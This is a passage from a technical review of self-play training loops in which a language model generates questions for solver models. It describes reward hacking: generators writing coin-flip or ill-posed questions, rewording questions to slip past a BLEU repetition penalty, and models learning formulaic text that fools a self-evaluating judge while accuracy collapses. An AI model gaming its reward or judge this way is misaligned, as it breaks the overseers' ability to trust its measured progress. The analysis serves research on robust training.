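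Training without this check barely improved Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Its average score rose from 48.2 to 49.5 on three general question-answering benchmarks and from 36.5 to 36.7 on four benchmarks that require combining facts. With the check, the averages rose to 58.5 and 38.2. Most of the benchmarks used 500 questions, so a difference of a point or two means little, but chance is unlikely to explain the nine-point gap between the two training runs on the general benchmarks.

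Lu and colleagues also add irrelevant documents to the ones the solver reads during the check. Suppose the generator has found five biographies and asks, "Who is the earliest-born individual?" The question has a clear answer among those five biographies but not in an open search. Adding an unrelated biography of someone born earlier would expose the problem. Four irrelevant documents gave the best averages, 60.0 and 41.6, while seven gave 57.8 and 35.9. They think too many documents confuse the solver during the check.

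They also found a real case of this kind of hacking. Given the answer Otis Williams, the generator searched for his name, found a page about him as the founder of The Temptations, a vocal group, and wrote the question "Temptations singer". The group has had many singers, but the documents featured Williams prominently, so a solver could easily give the expected answer from them. When the solver did its own search, it got a first result about another singer, Terry Weeks, and answered incorrectly.

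Random documents would rarely reveal that this question is ambiguous, because very few of them mention another member of The Temptations. Also searching with the question's own words, and checking whether the results support a second answer, would probably work better.

### Two solvers and a cross-check

Another way to define difficulty is to compare two solvers. Pratt, Park and colleagues (2026), in *ASK-E*, count a question as a success if exactly one of the two answers it correctly. If both are right, the question is too easy for that pair, and if both are wrong, it is too hard. The paper uses two solvers because a generator can easily make one solver fail by asking an impossible question, whereas writing a question with a difficulty between two ability levels requires some understanding of how to solve it.

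In the benchmark version of Ask-E, each session starts with four practice questions. After each one, the generator receives both solvers' answers and a short summary of how they reached them. It then writes a final question, which goes to the two solvers and to a third model, the cross-check solver, which answers it three times. If those three answers agree, the shared answer becomes the answer key; otherwise, the question does not count.

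The benchmark has twenty solvers, which make 190 pairs, and each generator plays ten sessions with every pair. Of the five generators that Pratt and colleagues tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, succeeding in 44.9% of sessions. Qwen3.5-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro succeeded in about 37%, Qwen3.5-4B in 27.2% and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite in 25.2%. When Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote questions without the practice questions, its success rate fell to 16.3%, and 81.7% of the outcomes were too easy.

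Pratt and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B as the generator. The solvers were twelve models with frozen weights, none better at mathematics than the generator. A success earned a reward of 1, a question that was too easy earned 0.2, and one that was too hard earned −0.2. The researchers found it helpful to favour easy questions over hard ones, possibly because unclear questions tend to be classed as too hard.

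The generator became slightly better at answering competition problems, although it was never rewarded for correct answers. The table shows its average accuracy before training and after 200 steps, with the second figure averaged over three training runs.

| Benchmark | Problems | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2022–2024 | 90 | 68.06% | 67.36% |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 54.17% | 57.22% |
| HMMT February 2025 | 30 | 45.00% | 45.97% |
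| IMO-AnswerBench | 400 | 43.91% | 44.90% |

Over all 550 problems, the gain is about 0.8 points. The largest improvement is on a test of only 30 problems, where random variation in the sampled answers could easily shift the score by two or three points. A small real gain is plausible, because the generator practices solving when it works out a solution to each question it drafts.

Training uses a much weaker check than the benchmark does. A copy of the generator, with its current weights, answers the final question once, and that answer becomes the key. Suppose the question is a coin flip and each solver picks heads half the time. Whatever the key is, exactly one solver matches it in 50% of sessions, which counts as a success. The small rewards for the other outcomes cancel, leaving an expected reward of 0.5. Qwen3.5-4B succeeded only 27.2% of the time on the benchmark, which has a wider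 range of solvers, so coin flips could well have earned it a higher reward than its ordinary questions did.

In the benchmark, if the third model flips a fair coin three times, all three results match only a quarter of the time. A coin-flip question therefore succeeds in 12.5% of sessions, which is worse than writing questions without any practice rounds. If all the models favour heads to the same degree, the success rate can rise slightly, to at most 16.7%.

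Three matching answers from one model show only that the model is consistent. In the tree-planting question, suppose one solver always answers 20, while the other solver and the third model always answer 21. The question then succeeds every time, even though the two solvers differ only in how they read it. Asking the third model more often would not help.

Pratt and colleagues name the coin flip as a possible exploit. They say they have not observed it, and that the requirement for three matching answers rejects about 1% of sessions or fewer. But that requirement applies to the benchmark, and the training check has no equivalent. Training also omits a step that treats differently formatted answers, such as "1" and "x = 1", as equal, so a difference in formatting could be mistaken for a difference in ability.

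Two further analyses suggest that coin flips are uncommon in the benchmark. When Pratt and colleagues replaced the third model with Claude Opus 5, no generator's success rate changed by more than 0.6 points. They also found that the weaker solver was right in only 75 (8.8%) of Gemini 3.1 Pro's 853 successes. Coin flips would favour each solver about equally, so at face value they made up at most about 18% of the successes. The true limit could be somewhat higher, because the same sessions determine which solver counts as the weaker one.

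Neither analysis includes questions from the trained generator, the model with the strongest incentive to write coin flips. Regrading a sample of its questions with three answers from an independent model would be a more direct test.

### Rewarding disagreement between solvers

*Beyond Uncertainty* (Selvendran and Zhang, 2026) keeps R-Zero's loop but adds a reward for disagreement between solvers. The added reward is meant to catch questions that one solver answers confidently because of its own biases. Such questions look easy when difficulty is judged by the share of a solver's answers that match its most common one. Two of the three solvers are the same trained Qwen3-4B model run at different temperatures, which set how random its answers are, and the third is a three-billion-parameter Llama model.

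Each solver answers ten times, and a program finds its most common answer. The disagreement term is the entropy of the three most common answers, divided by log 3. Entropy measures how evenly a set of answers is spread. The term is 0 if all three solvers have the same most common answer, 0.58 if two of them do, and 1 if all three differ. Before the repetition penalty, the full reward is

min(p, 1 − p) + 0.5 × disagreement

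where p is the majority share among all thirty answers.

This reward also favors questions that solvers can only answer by guessing, such as the result of a coin flip. For a fair coin, the first part of the reward averages 0.428. The solvers' most common answers split two to one in three-quarters of cases, so the disagreement term averages 0.435, for a total reward of 0.645. Selvendran and Zhang illustrate their reward with a question to which both versions of the Qwen solver always answer A and the Llama model always answers B. That question scores 0.623, slightly less than the coin flip. A question with three equally likely answers scores about 0.72.

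In the illustration, if A is correct, the Qwen solver already answers the question perfectly and has nothing to learn from it. Adding a weaker model to the group can therefore make trivial questions earn rewards again.

Selvendran and Zhang report an average gain of 1.34 points over R-Zero on three competition-level benchmarks and a loss of 0.60 points on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems. The R-Zero solver had completed one round of training, while the new solver was trained for an additional round with the new reward, so some of the gain may come from the extra training.

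Their training figures also don't show what kind of questions the generator was learning to write. The disagreement term rose from 0.609 to 0.718 over eight batches. If all three solvers responded each time, the reported averages and standard deviations imply that the share of questions on which each solver had a different most common answer grew from about 31% to 42%. The other part of the reward stayed near 0.2, which is too low for most of the questions to have been fair coin flips. But when the three most common answers all differ, that part can fall below one third only if the pooled answers are widely scattered. Very hard questions and very vague ones both fit this pattern, and Selvendran and Zhang don't report checking whether the disputed questions had definite answers.

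A measure from active learning, the study of which examples are most worth labelling, gives coin flips no reward. Neil Houlsby and colleagues proposed it in 2011. For a group of solvers, it is the entropy of their pooled answers minus the average entropy of each solver's own answers. This difference is called mutual information. For a coin flip, both entropies are log 2, so the result is 0. If two solvers are each certain but disagree, the pooled entropy is log 2 and each solver's entropy is 0, so the result is log 2, or about 0.69.

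The table compares this measure with Selvendran and Zhang's reward for three solvers, leaving out the repetition penalty.

| Question | Disagreement reward | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| All three solvers always give the same answer | 0 | 0 |
| Fair coin flip | 0.645 | 0 |
| Sound problem; each solver is right half the time and otherwise makes the same mistake | 0.645 | 0 |
| Sound problem; two solvers always answer A and one always answers B | 0.623 | 0.64 |
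| Ambiguous question; two solvers always choose one reading and one always chooses the other | 0.623 | 0.64 |

Mutual information removes the reward for the coin flip, but also for the sound problem that every solver gets right half the time. It treats the randomness in each solver's answers as something no training could remove. That is true of a coin, but a solver can learn to answer a hard problem consistently, and R-Zero's reward is meant to find such problems. Mutual information also doesn't separate the last two rows, because solvers that confidently choose different readings look the same as solvers with different abilities.

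Mutual information between solvers and their answers is difficult to estimate from a few answers. Suppose three solvers each answer a vague question ten times and all thirty answers are different. The pooled entropy is log 30 and each solver's own entropy is log 10, so the estimate is the difference, log 3, which is the highest possible value for three solvers. The true value could be 0, because all three may be drawing at random from the same large set of answers. A designer who uses mutual information needs many more samples, or a rule that excludes questions whose answers hardly ever repeat.

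## Rejecting ill-posed questions

Many training loops have no document, program or search to settle whether a question has a definite answer, so they need a separate test for ill-posed questions. The tests that take the least compute check the format of the generator's output or reuse answers the solver has already given. Asking a language model to judge each question can catch more ill-posed questions, but the generator may learn to write ones that the judge wrongly accepts.

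### Format checks

R-Zero's check for question tags catches truncated outputs and outputs that contain no question. It doesn't catch "What is the area of a triangle with sides 3, 4 and 8?", which has the right format even though no such triangle exists (the two shorter sides add up to less than the longest).

The size of the penalty matters too. R-Zero gives 0 to both malformed outputs and trivial questions, so GRPO cannot favour one over the other. *Questioning the Questions*, which reran R-Zero, gives malformed outputs −1 in its own loop, which separates the two. But a large penalty can outweigh the difficulty reward. For example, three questions in a group of four might earn 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, while the fourth output is malformed. If the malformed output earns 0, the weakest question has an advantage of −0.65. If it earns −1, the same question has an advantage of +0.22, so GRPO reinforces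 it. This effect fades once the generator has learned the format.

Checks on the text can cover more than tags. In *Verifier-Backed Hard Problem Generation for Mathematical Reasoning*, Lai, Feng and colleagues (2026) use a program to reject outputs that have no final answer, have more than one, or just copy the example problem from the prompt. These checks don't test whether the mathematics makes sense.

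### What the consistency filter keeps

Huang and colleagues expect R-Zero's consistency filter to remove ill-posed questions, which often have very low majority shares, and scores did fall when they trained without it. (The paper's text puts the drop in general reasoning at "over 6 points", but its scores give 4.5.)

Li and colleagues sampled 200 unfiltered questions from each of R-Zero's first five rounds and asked GPT-5.6-Sol, an OpenAI model, whether each one was valid. The valid share fell from 76.5% in round one to 39.5% in round five. The filter in this rerun kept questions with majority shares from 0.3 to 0.8, and only 27.64% of the round-five questions that passed it were valid.

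If both round-five percentages describe the same 200 questions, the only counts that fit are 123 questions kept, 34 of them valid, and 77 dropped, 45 of them valid. The filter would then have kept 43% of the valid questions and 74% of the ill-posed ones.

The filter favours ill-posed questions because it sets both a lower and an upper limit on the majority share, the fraction of the solver's attempts that give the most common answer. When the solver can handle a valid question, most of its attempts reach the same answer, and the filter drops the question as too easy. An ill-posed question has no correct answer to converge on, so its majority share is more likely to stay between the limits. As the solver gets better at mathematics, the majority share exceeds the upper limit on more of the valid questions, but this improvement doesn't make ambiguous questions any clearer.

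Li and colleagues also classified 1,317 ill-posed questions from R-Zero's filtered training sets. Of these, 28.9% contained a contradiction, 27.5% had no solution, 23.9% were ambiguous and 13.7% lacked information. A contradiction can split the solver's answers as an ambiguity does, because the solver usually answers anyway. For the impossible triangle, the solver might ignore the longest side in some attempts, assume a right angle and give an area of 6. In others, it might use Heron's formula, which finds a triangle's area from its sides, get a negative number under the square root, drop the minus sign and give 7.7.

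Huang and colleagues can still be right about low majority shares. The filter dropped 45 valid questions and 32 ill-posed ones. Suppose that 40 of the valid questions and 10 of the ill-posed ones had majority shares above the band, and the rest had shares below it. The lower limit alone would then have raised the proportion of valid questions from 39.5% to 43%, and the upper limit alone would have cut it to 26%.

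The filter can also improve training while making the mix of questions worse. R-Zero's solver trains on five answers per question. If all five match the pseudo-label, every advantage is zero, so dropping the question loses nothing. If the answers vary and only one matches, that answer gets an advantage of +2, which pushes the solver hard towards a label that is close to arbitrary. Removing such questions can help even if many of those that remain are ill-posed. The run without the filter also lasted only three rounds, and more of the questions were probably still valid that early in training.

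### Whether ill-posed questions cause the decline

R-Zero's scores rise for a few rounds and then fall, and the decline starts later in larger models. Huang and colleagues doubt that wrong pseudo-labels are the main cause, because their smallest and largest models began to decline at very different levels of label accuracy. Label accuracy also never differed by more than 3.4 points between the model sizes they tested in any round, so it cannot explain why the smaller models declined sooner.

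But small models may tolerate fewer wrong labels. The results show that the models do not all start to decline at the same level of noise. They do not establish whether noise causes the decline in each model.

Li and colleagues tested the effect of ill-posed questions more directly, by repairing them. They took 766 valid questions and 507 ill-posed ones, and had GPT-5.6-Sol repair the ill-posed ones while keeping the topic and changing the difficulty as little as possible. They then trained one copy of Qwen3-4B-Base on the original set and another on the repaired set. The two solvers performed similarly at first and then diverged. The untrained model's mathematics average was 46.17. By the end of training, the original set, in which 40% of the questions were ill-posed, had raised it to only 46.54, while the repaired set had raised it to 49.91.

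This is good evidence that ill-posed questions contribute to the decline. They may teach the solver something harmful, or they may just take the place of useful questions. Training on the 766 valid questions alone would help separate these explanations. The repairs also came from a model far stronger than the solver, so the repaired questions may be better in ways unrelated to validity.

In round ten of R-Zero, GPT-5.6-Sol judged 49% of the new questions valid, more than in round five, but the solver's majority answer was correct for only 2.06% of the valid questions with verified answers. That figure counts missing answers as wrong, so part of the drop may come from the solver failing to produce any usable answer. Either way, a well-posed question would almost always have entered training with a wrong label or none.

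### Training the solver to answer INVALID

To prevent the decline, Li and colleagues train the solver to recognise ill-posed questions and then use it as the judge. Their method, R-Quest, also includes a test for repeated questions.

The training examples come from R-Zero's filtered questions, in equal numbers from each of the first five rounds. GPT-5.6-Sol decides whether each question is valid and solves the valid ones in a separate step. After further checks on the answers, 1,943 questions remain for training, 1,141 of them ill-posed, and another 297 are held out for testing.

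The solver earns 1 for correctly answering a valid question or for answering INVALID to an ill-posed one. It earns −0.5 for rejecting a valid question and 0 for any other wrong answer. The penalty is there to discourage the solver from rejecting too much, but it is a weak deterrent on hard questions. Let q be the probability that a question is ill-posed, given what the solver can work out, and let a be the probability that the solver answers correctly if the question is valid. Answering INVALID earns q − 0.5(1 − q) on average, while attempting an answer earns a(1 − q). INVALID is the better choice when

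q > (0.5 + a) / (1.5 + a)

If the solver is certain to answer a valid version correctly, rejecting the question earns more expected reward only when the probability that it is invalid exceeds 0.6. If the solver has no chance of answering correctly, this threshold falls to one third. The reward can therefore encourage the solver to reject a hard question that is more likely valid than not, although the prompt says not to answer INVALID merely because a question is difficult. Doubling the penalty to 1 would raise the lower threshold to one half.

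The choice of examples may add to this bias. Li and colleagues count a question as invalid if GPT-5.6-Sol reports being unable to judge it reliably, and they discard valid questions whose answers they cannot verify. These rules probably leave the solver with few examples of valid but extremely hard questions.

Once the loop starts, the solver responds nine times to each new question and may answer INVALID. If u is the share of INVALID responses, the validity gate is 1/2 − u. If the gate is negative, its value is the generator's reward, which ranges from about −0.06 for five INVALID responses to −0.5 for nine. If the gate is positive, the solver answers ten more times under ordinary instructions, and the generator's reward is min(p, 1 − p), where p is the share of those answers that match the most common one. A question that fails the repetition test gets a reward of 0 instead.

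Because the penalty is graded, GRPO has a training signal even when every question in a group is ill-posed. But a question that gets four INVALID responses out of nine earns as much as one that gets none. If each response to the coin-flip question has a 50% chance of being INVALID, the question passes the gate half the time and earns about 0.12 on average before the repetition test, which is more than a trivial question earns. The average reward doesn't drop to zero until the chance of an INVALID response reaches about 58%.

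After each generator update, the same gate and a consistency filter select questions for the solver, which again trains on majority-vote pseudo-labels. The examples that GPT-5.6-Sol labelled make up one tenth of each training set, so that the solver keeps its ability to reject questions.

### R-Quest over ten rounds

Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 46.17 on mathematics before training. With R-Quest, its average peaked at 51.92 in round ten, by which time R-Zero's had fallen to 34.60. Most of this 17-point gap is due to R-Zero's collapse, and stopping R-Zero at its peak of 49.10 would leave it only 2.8 points behind. But R-Quest scored above that peak in every round, so a designer using it would not have to guess when to stop.

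Li and colleagues also tested the method with parts removed. The table gives average scores, using the best of the first five rounds in each domain.

| Version | Mathematics | Code | General reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 46.17 | 58.79 | 28.79 |
| R-Zero | 49.10 | 59.27 | 31.21 |
| R-Quest without validity feedback | 50.27 | 61.28 | 31.53 |
| R-Quest with a frozen validity judge | 49.93 | 61.85 | 32.39 |
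| R-Quest without the repetition test | 51.02 | 61.98 | 31.80 |
| Full R-Quest | 51.64 | 62.69 | 32.75 |

The differences are small over five rounds but grow later. Over ten rounds, the version without validity feedback collapsed, while the version without the repetition test declined mildly and stayed above the untrained model.

The frozen judge is the solver as it was before the loop began. Li and colleagues conclude from its lower scores that the judge has to keep training. That is plausible, because the generator can adapt to a fixed judge's mistakes, but the evidence is weak. In mathematics, the frozen judge did slightly worse than no validity feedback, entirely because of AIME 2025, a test of only 30 problems. It did about half a point better on the other six mathematics benchmarks.

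The judge rejects many valid questions. On the 297 held-out questions, the round-ten solver, acting as judge, rejected 86.36% of the ill-posed ones, compared with 10% to 26% for R-Zero's solvers. But its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on valid and ill-posed questions, was 72.93%, so it accepted only 59.5% of the valid questions (72 of 121). The reward thresholds suggest that many of the 49 valid questions it rejected were hard, and the generator loses reward for writing questions like these.

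Even so, the generator's output improved. GPT-5.6-Sol classified 88.0% of its unfiltered questions as valid in round one and between 94.5% and 97.5% from round four onwards. The pseudo-labels remained much less reliable. In round ten, the majority answer was correct for 54.69% of the valid questions with verified answers.

All of these validity figures depend on GPT-5.6-Sol, which labelled the training examples and then graded the results. If it mistakes some kind of ill-posed question for a valid one, the solver can learn the same mistake and the generator can exploit it, and the final grades will not reveal the problem. The benchmark scores are more independent because a different model, Qwen3-32B, compares the solver's answers with the benchmarks' own answer keys. A human check of a few hundred questions from the later rounds would help settle how many were really valid.

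R-Quest also has an advantage over R-Zero because its labelled examples include several hundred valid questions with verified answers. Learning to reject questions raised the solver's mathematics average only from 46.17 to 47.07 before the first round. But training on correct answers again in every round may keep the solver stable regardless of the gate. Adding the same examples to R-Zero, without the gate, would show how much of the improvement comes from the examples.

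### How a model learns to please its judge

The clearest evidence that training can defeat a judge comes from models that write answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on grade-school mathematics problems without using the correct answers. The model being trained also served as the evaluator. It read each solution with the question "Is the answer correct?", and the reward was the logarithm of the probability it gave to "Yes". Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, close to what the same training achieved with an answer key.

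When Rentschler and Roberts continued training far beyond that point, the reward kept rising but accuracy fell sharply. The solutions became formulaic, with phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer", and some repeated the final answer over and over. Averaging the verdicts of four different models made the reward smoother but did not prevent the collapse. Putting the correct answer in the evaluator's prompt for 10% of the problems kept accuracy stable, and with 1% it declined only slightly.

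A question generator could use the same trick, because it writes the text that the judge reads. For example, it could add "these conditions determine a unique value" to a question whose conditions do not. Four judges might all accept the claim, so adding more judges may not help.

R-Quest's design reduces this risk. The solver must attempt the question before deciding whether it is valid, so it has a chance to find the flaw. Once five of the nine responses accept the question, the generator gains nothing more from the gate, whereas in Rentschler and Roberts's experiment any increase in the evaluator's confidence raised the reward. The labelled examples that R-Quest mixes into each round may also anchor the judge, much as the known answers did.

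The held-out questions cannot show whether the generator has learned to fool the judge, because the generator did not write them for that judge. A judge could keep rejecting 86% of the old ill-posed questions while accepting every new kind. GPT-5.6-Sol judged a high share of R-Quest's new questions to be valid, which is better evidence to the extent that its verdicts are reliable.

### Other ways to judge questions

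In VHG, a method from Lai and colleagues, the generator writes both a problem and a reference answer, and a separate judge checks the pair. If the judge accepts it, the generator's reward is 1 minus the solve rate. Otherwise, the reward is 0.

They first tested VHG on indefinite integrals, where the problem is a function and the reference answer is its antiderivative. SymPy, a program for symbolic mathematics, differentiates the answer and checks that the result matches the problem. In one example, the generator started from x − arctan x and produced (2x arctan x − x²)/(1 + x²)², which is the derivative of (x − arctan x)/(1 + x²). Finding the antiderivative is much harder than differentiating, which is routine.

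The generator cannot get SymPy to accept a wrong derivative, so it has to write valid problems to receive any reward. During training, validity improved first, and the problems became harder later. After three rounds, the solver's accuracy on a set of competition integrals had risen from 28.8% to 51.0%, while R-Zero never exceeded 31.9%. VHG also gives its generator existing problems to build on and worked examples of how to do so, so the gain cannot be attributed to the verifier alone. Ordinary GRPO training without a generator reached 38.8%, or 42.9% with those worked examples added.

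For general mathematics, Lai and colleagues replace SymPy with a language model, which Li and colleagues identify as GPT-5.4. The average score rose from 56.8% to 69.0%, and VHG beat R-Zero on every benchmark except one of grade-school problems. But this judge can mistakenly accept ill-posed questions, and the reward then gives them a high score. If the judge accepts 40% of ill-posed questions and the solver never matches their reference answers, these questions receive 0.4 on average. A valid question that the solver gets right three times in four receives only 0.25. A reward that peaks at a solve rate of one half would give much less to a question whose reference answer the solver never matches.

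Xu, Miao and colleagues (2026) found in *RISE* that, without a judge, their generator came to favour questions asking for estimates of quantities that cannot be determined from a single image. The solver gives different estimates on different attempts, so the questions look difficult. The share of questions that were valid and had correct pseudo-labels fell below 10%.

RISE uses the current solver as the judge. The generator's reward is min(p, 1 − p), where p is the share of the solver's answers that agree, plus 0.2 if the judge accepts the question and a bonus of up to 0.2 for covering neglected skills. Because these terms are added together, difficulty can make up for a failed validity check. Without the skill bonus, a rejected question can earn 0.5 if the solver's answers split evenly, while an accepted question on which eight of ten answers agree earns 0.4. The judge also screens the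 questions and pseudo-labels before the solver trains on them, so the solver does not train on rejected questions, even though the generator can still be rewarded for them.

Xu and colleagues tested the judge without the skill bonus. After 60 training steps, the solver averaged 51.71 on seven visual benchmarks with the judge and 44.85 without it, compared with 48.17 before training. The generator and solver took turns training, switching every five updates. When they switched every 20 updates, the judge made much less difference: the solver scored 50.80 with it and 49.96 without it. Frequent switching may give the generator more chances to exploit the current solver. Removing the judge removes both the reward term and the screening, so these results don't show which of them prevents the drop in score.

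Xu and colleagues also checked whether the generator was learning to exploit the judge's errors. At each stage of another run, they compared the judge's decisions on newly generated samples with those of Qwen3.5-Plus, a separate model. Measured against Qwen3.5-Plus, the judge rejected about 90% of the bad samples throughout, and about 70% of the samples it rejected were bad. The 90% figure should have fallen if the generator had increasingly produced bad samples that the judge accepted. This is a better test than a fixed set of held-out questions, although it would miss any weakness that Qwen3.5-Plus shares with the judge.

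*Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (Kuba, Gu and colleagues, 2025) uses open-ended requests that have no single correct answer. One model both generates the requests and answers them, as generator and solver. A separate reward model scores the answers, and the generator earns more when the scores are low. Kuba and colleagues report that some runs degenerated into "adversarial nonsense". Their main example is the solver, which learned to answer most requests in Python because a particular reward model scored Python answers highly.

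Their remedy is to add a quality score from a frozen copy of the starting model to the rewards for both roles. Only two of the score's seven yes-or-no criteria concern the request itself, namely whether the task is identifiable and whether the request is clear, specific and well structured. The other five concern the response, so easy requests tend to score higher and the score partly cancels the reward for difficulty.

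A generator could satisfy both criteria for requests, clarity and specificity, while asking for something impossible. For example, one of the paper's sample prompts asks for instructions to build a submarine that can dive to 100 metres using only a 12-litre scuba tank, which no honest response could provide.

Kuba and colleagues say the quality score let training continue more or less indefinitely, but its measured benefit is tiny. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 instructions, the trained model beat the untrained one 40.6% of the time with the quality score and 40.1% without it, a difference of about four instructions.

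*J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) also uses a judge for open-ended tasks, but the judge scores only the solver's answers. The generator's reward is 1 minus the average score, less a repetition penalty, and the only other check on the question is its format. The generator can therefore get a high reward for an impossible task that leads to only bad answers. *J-Zero* trains the solver on the tasks whose answers vary most in score, which should exclude many such tasks, but this selection does not affect the generator's reward.

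J-Zero retrains its judge each round on two kinds of answer pairs. In one, the solver's answer is ranked above the generator's. In the other, an answer built from smaller subtasks is ranked above a direct one. Claude Opus 4.8, used as an outside check, rated the subtask answer higher in only 21.1% of first-round comparisons, excluding ties, and in fewer than half until round four, though the figure later rose to between 70% and 80%. J-Zero kept improving for ten rounds, while the version with a frozen judge levelled off after three. Retraining evidently helps the judge tell good answers from better ones, but it includes no examples of ill-posed tasks to reject.

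The table shows how much an ill-posed question can earn in each loop, before any repetition penalty or skill bonus.

| Loop | If the judge rejects the question | If the judge accepts it |
|---|---|---|
| R-Quest, from Li and colleagues | −0.5 to −0.06 | Up to 0.5 |
| VHG, from Lai and colleagues | 0 | Up to 1 |
| RISE, from Xu and colleagues | Up to 0.5 | Up to 0.7 |
| Language Self-Play, from Kuba and colleagues | Loses up to 2 of 7 quality points directly | Keeps those points |
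| J-Zero, from Chu and colleagues | The judge does not assess questions | Up to 1 for any well-formatted task |

R-Quest has the safest reward of the five when the judge is a language model, because rejection always lowers the generator's reward and a mistake by the judge never gives the generator more reward than a good question can. For mathematics that a program can check, VHG's symbolic verifier is safer still.

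None of these experiments shows that a language-model judge stays reliable over a long training run. R-Quest and J-Zero update the generator five times per round, so ten rounds amount to only 50 updates, and RISE stopped after 60 steps. Rentschler and Roberts saw the collapse only after training well past the point where accuracy levelled off, so a generator might also start to fool its judge only after more training than these runs included.

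## Preventing repeated questions

A validity judge reads one question at a time, so if it accepts a question, it will usually accept the same question with new numbers. The difficulty reward also scores each question separately, using only the solver's answers to it, so the fiftieth version of a question can receive as much reward as the first. To discourage repetition, the designer needs a reward term that compares questions with one another, and must decide when two questions count as the same.

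### Why difficulty alone leads to repetition

The generator's expected reward is the sum, over every question it might write, of the question's reward times its probability. This sum is highest when all the probability is on the questions with the highest reward. Variety doesn't raise the sum, and lowers it whenever one type of question earns slightly more than the others. R-Zero's prompt doesn't add variety either, because it is the same every time.

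The penalty for drifting from the earlier policy does little to prevent repetition. If training ran to its optimum with R-Zero's penalty weight of 0.01, a question type with a reward of 0.75 would become more likely relative to one with a reward of 0.70 by a factor of e^(0.05/0.01), or about 148. R-Zero updates the generator only five times per round, which stops it far short of this optimum, so repetition should build up over several rounds. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026), a paper on training task generators with an estimate of difficulty that takes less compute, cites evidence that a drift penalty can even narrow a model's outputs.

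The solver's progress discourages repetition, because once the solver has practised a type of question, its answers agree more often and the reward for that type falls. But the generator can restore the difficulty by using larger numbers or adding a condition, which is a much smaller change than inventing a new type.

### R-Zero's penalty for shared wording

R-Zero subtracts a repetition penalty based on BLEU, a measure from machine translation. BLEU calculates the proportion of one-, two-, three- and four-word sequences in one text that also appear in another. It takes the geometric mean of the four proportions and lowers the result if the first text is shorter. Identical texts score 1, and texts that share little wording score close to 0. Huang and colleagues chose BLEU for speed because the calculation runs many times during training. They define the distance between two questions as 1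 minus their BLEU score.

A clustering program then starts with every question in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two closest clusters until no two are closer than 0.5. The distance between two clusters is the average distance over all pairs of questions with one from each cluster. Each question's reward then drops by its cluster's share of the batch.

When Huang and colleagues removed this crude penalty, the solver's mathematics average fell from 49.07 to 45.76 and its general reasoning average from 31.15 to 28.73. The mathematics average was then only 1.4 points above that of a solver trained on questions from an untrained generator. Most of the benefit of training the generator therefore seems to have depended on the penalty, though each result comes from a single run.

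### How rewording defeats the penalty

BLEU still groups questions that differ only by small edits. *R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026), a paper from a different group than R-Quest's, lists sets of repeated questions to show where BLEU fails. One set has three wordings of the same task, counting the arrangements of the letters in MATHEMATICS with no two vowels adjacent. Under R-Zero's settings, however, the distances between the three are about 0.37, 0.43 and 0.52, which puts them all in one cluster. The questions in another set ask for the smallest n such that n, n + 1 and n + 2 are divisible by three given numbers. When only those numbers change, the distances are less than 0.3, so BLEU groups these questions as well.

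Giving the same problem a new story gets around the penalty much better. One question might be "A farmer keeps hens and rabbits with 35 heads and 94 legs between them. How many are rabbits?" and another "A garage holds 35 motorcycles and cars. Together they stand on 94 wheels. How many cars are there?" Both lead to the same two equations and have the answer 12. Their BLEU score is about 0.03, so the penalty treats them as unrelated.

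Many of R-Zero's questions repeat the same few types, and BLEU does not group all the repeats together. R-Quest (Li et al.) used GPT-5.6-Sol to group 200 questions by mathematical set-up and task. The questions had all passed the consistency filter in R-Zero's fifth round. The three largest types made up 59.5% of the sample, and BLEU split the largest type into 22 clusters.

In an invented batch of 128 questions, 44 are of one type, and each of those has a tent reward of 1. If the 44 form one cluster, each loses 44/128, or 0.34, and keeps 0.66. A one-of-a-kind question loses only 1/128, so it earns more than the repeated type even if the solver's ten answers split six to four. If the 44 instead form 22 clusters of two, each loses 2/128, or 0.016, and keeps 0.98. The one-of-a-kind question then earns more only if the answers split five to five.

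Even with perfect clusters, the penalty affects training only when questions in the same GRPO group receive different penalties. If all four questions in a group belong to one cluster, they all lose the same amount, and GRPO cancels the penalty when it subtracts the group mean. If one type of question makes up a third of the generator's output, about 1% of groups consist entirely of that type, but if it makes up four-fifths, 41% do. The penalty is therefore least effective when repetition is severe, so a designer should want it to act before one type dominates.

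Li, He and colleagues found that R-Zero's generator learned to satisfy the penalty, and its average deduction fell from round to round. But repetition, which they measured by the similarity of the questions' solutions, rose both within rounds and between them. A designer who tracked only the penalty would have concluded that the questions were becoming more varied.

### Random comparisons within a batch

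R-Quest asks a frozen copy of the base model whether two questions are variations of the same exercise. The model's instructions are to ignore changes in numbers, variables and other local details, but not to match questions merely because they share a broad topic.

A batch contains 2,048 candidate questions, so comparing every pair would take about 2.1 million judgements. Instead, the program compares each question with K others chosen at random, where K is 8 by default, for a total of 16,384. If the judge finds a single match, the question's reward is 0. Otherwise, the question keeps its full difficulty reward, provided that it also passes the validity gate. If p is the proportion of the other questions that the judge would call the same type, the chance of passing is approximately

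(1 − p)^K

Here p is a question type's share of the batch, not a solve rate or a majority share. Each of the 44 questions in the invented batch would pass about 4% of the time, and so would keep about 4% of its expected reward. Under R-Zero's penalty, it would keep 66% if the clusters were perfect and 98% if they were fragmented.

This reduced repetition considerably. In samples of 200 solver-training questions, the five largest question types grew from 17.0% in round one to 69.0% in round five with R-Zero, but made up only 24.0% in round five with R-Quest. GPT-5.6-Sol grouped the questions without being told which method or round each came from, and Li and colleagues averaged the results over three random orderings because the groups can depend on question order.

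The solver benefited less. The repetition test raised R-Zero's best mathematics average by 1.2 points, or by 0.6 points when validity feedback was already in place. On its own, the test did not prevent the ten-round collapse.

The test does not take earlier rounds into account, so a question type that makes up a third of the output in one round and disappears in the next is not penalized when it returns in the round after. The test also affects only the generator's reward. The program that picks the solver's training questions does not check for repeats.

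The results also depend on the judge's accuracy. If the judge misses half of the true matches, a question type with a 34% share passes about 22% of the time instead of 4%. If it wrongly matches 3% of unrelated pairs, it rejects 22% of the questions that have no real duplicate in the batch.

### Comparing solutions and remembering earlier rounds

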